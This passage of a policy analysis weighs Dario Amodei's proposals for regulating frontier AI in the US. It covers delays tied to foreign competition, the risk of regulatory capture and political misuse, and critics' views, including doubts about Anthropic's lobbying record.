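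The argument from competition also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If it can't, neither country wins by reaching superintelligence first. A sensible compromise is a law that lets an agency shorten a delay if foreign models come within, say, three months of American ones. The agency would need good intelligence on foreign models, because companies would have an incentive to exaggerate how close their rivals were.

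### Incumbents, officials and the public

Brivael Le Pogam, the AI company founder who objects to Amodei's plan, thinks regulation would let companies with "armies of lawyers" write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which protects a start-up while it stays small. But the start-up would face all the costs of compliance at once when it trained its first frontier model, and its established competitors would already have had years to learn what the regulator wanted.

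Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because a power to block any model that poses an "unacceptable risk" leaves much to the judgment of whoever holds it. A government could use the power to punish a company that criticised it or to protect one that its members had invested in. For the next two years, the officials would report to a president who opposes limits, so they might also not use the power at all. Congress could reduce these dangers by giving the power to an independent commission with members from both parties, requiring it to publish its reasons, and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. A fixed number, such as a compute cap, would give officials less room for favouritism than a judgment of risk, though they would still decide when to change it.

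People who want stricter limits also fear that companies will capture the regulator. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project share Lifland's doubts about risk assessment. They argue that approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch that Amodei's proposals would not stop AI progress from becoming dramatically faster.

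Yoon's criticism is too sweeping if regulators use their power to block a training run, since that could stop a company completely. If they don't, the criticism is fair, because the rest of the plan would mostly produce reports and short delays. The Casar–Sanders bill leaves less to regulators' discretion, since its pause would begin without proof that a particular model was dangerous, but it has more opponents. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and praised the bill's sponsors, did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

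Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will support its proposals in Congress. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent, which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei now proposes. Amodei says one of his top priorities will be passing as many of his principles as possible. Bullock wants someone to write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
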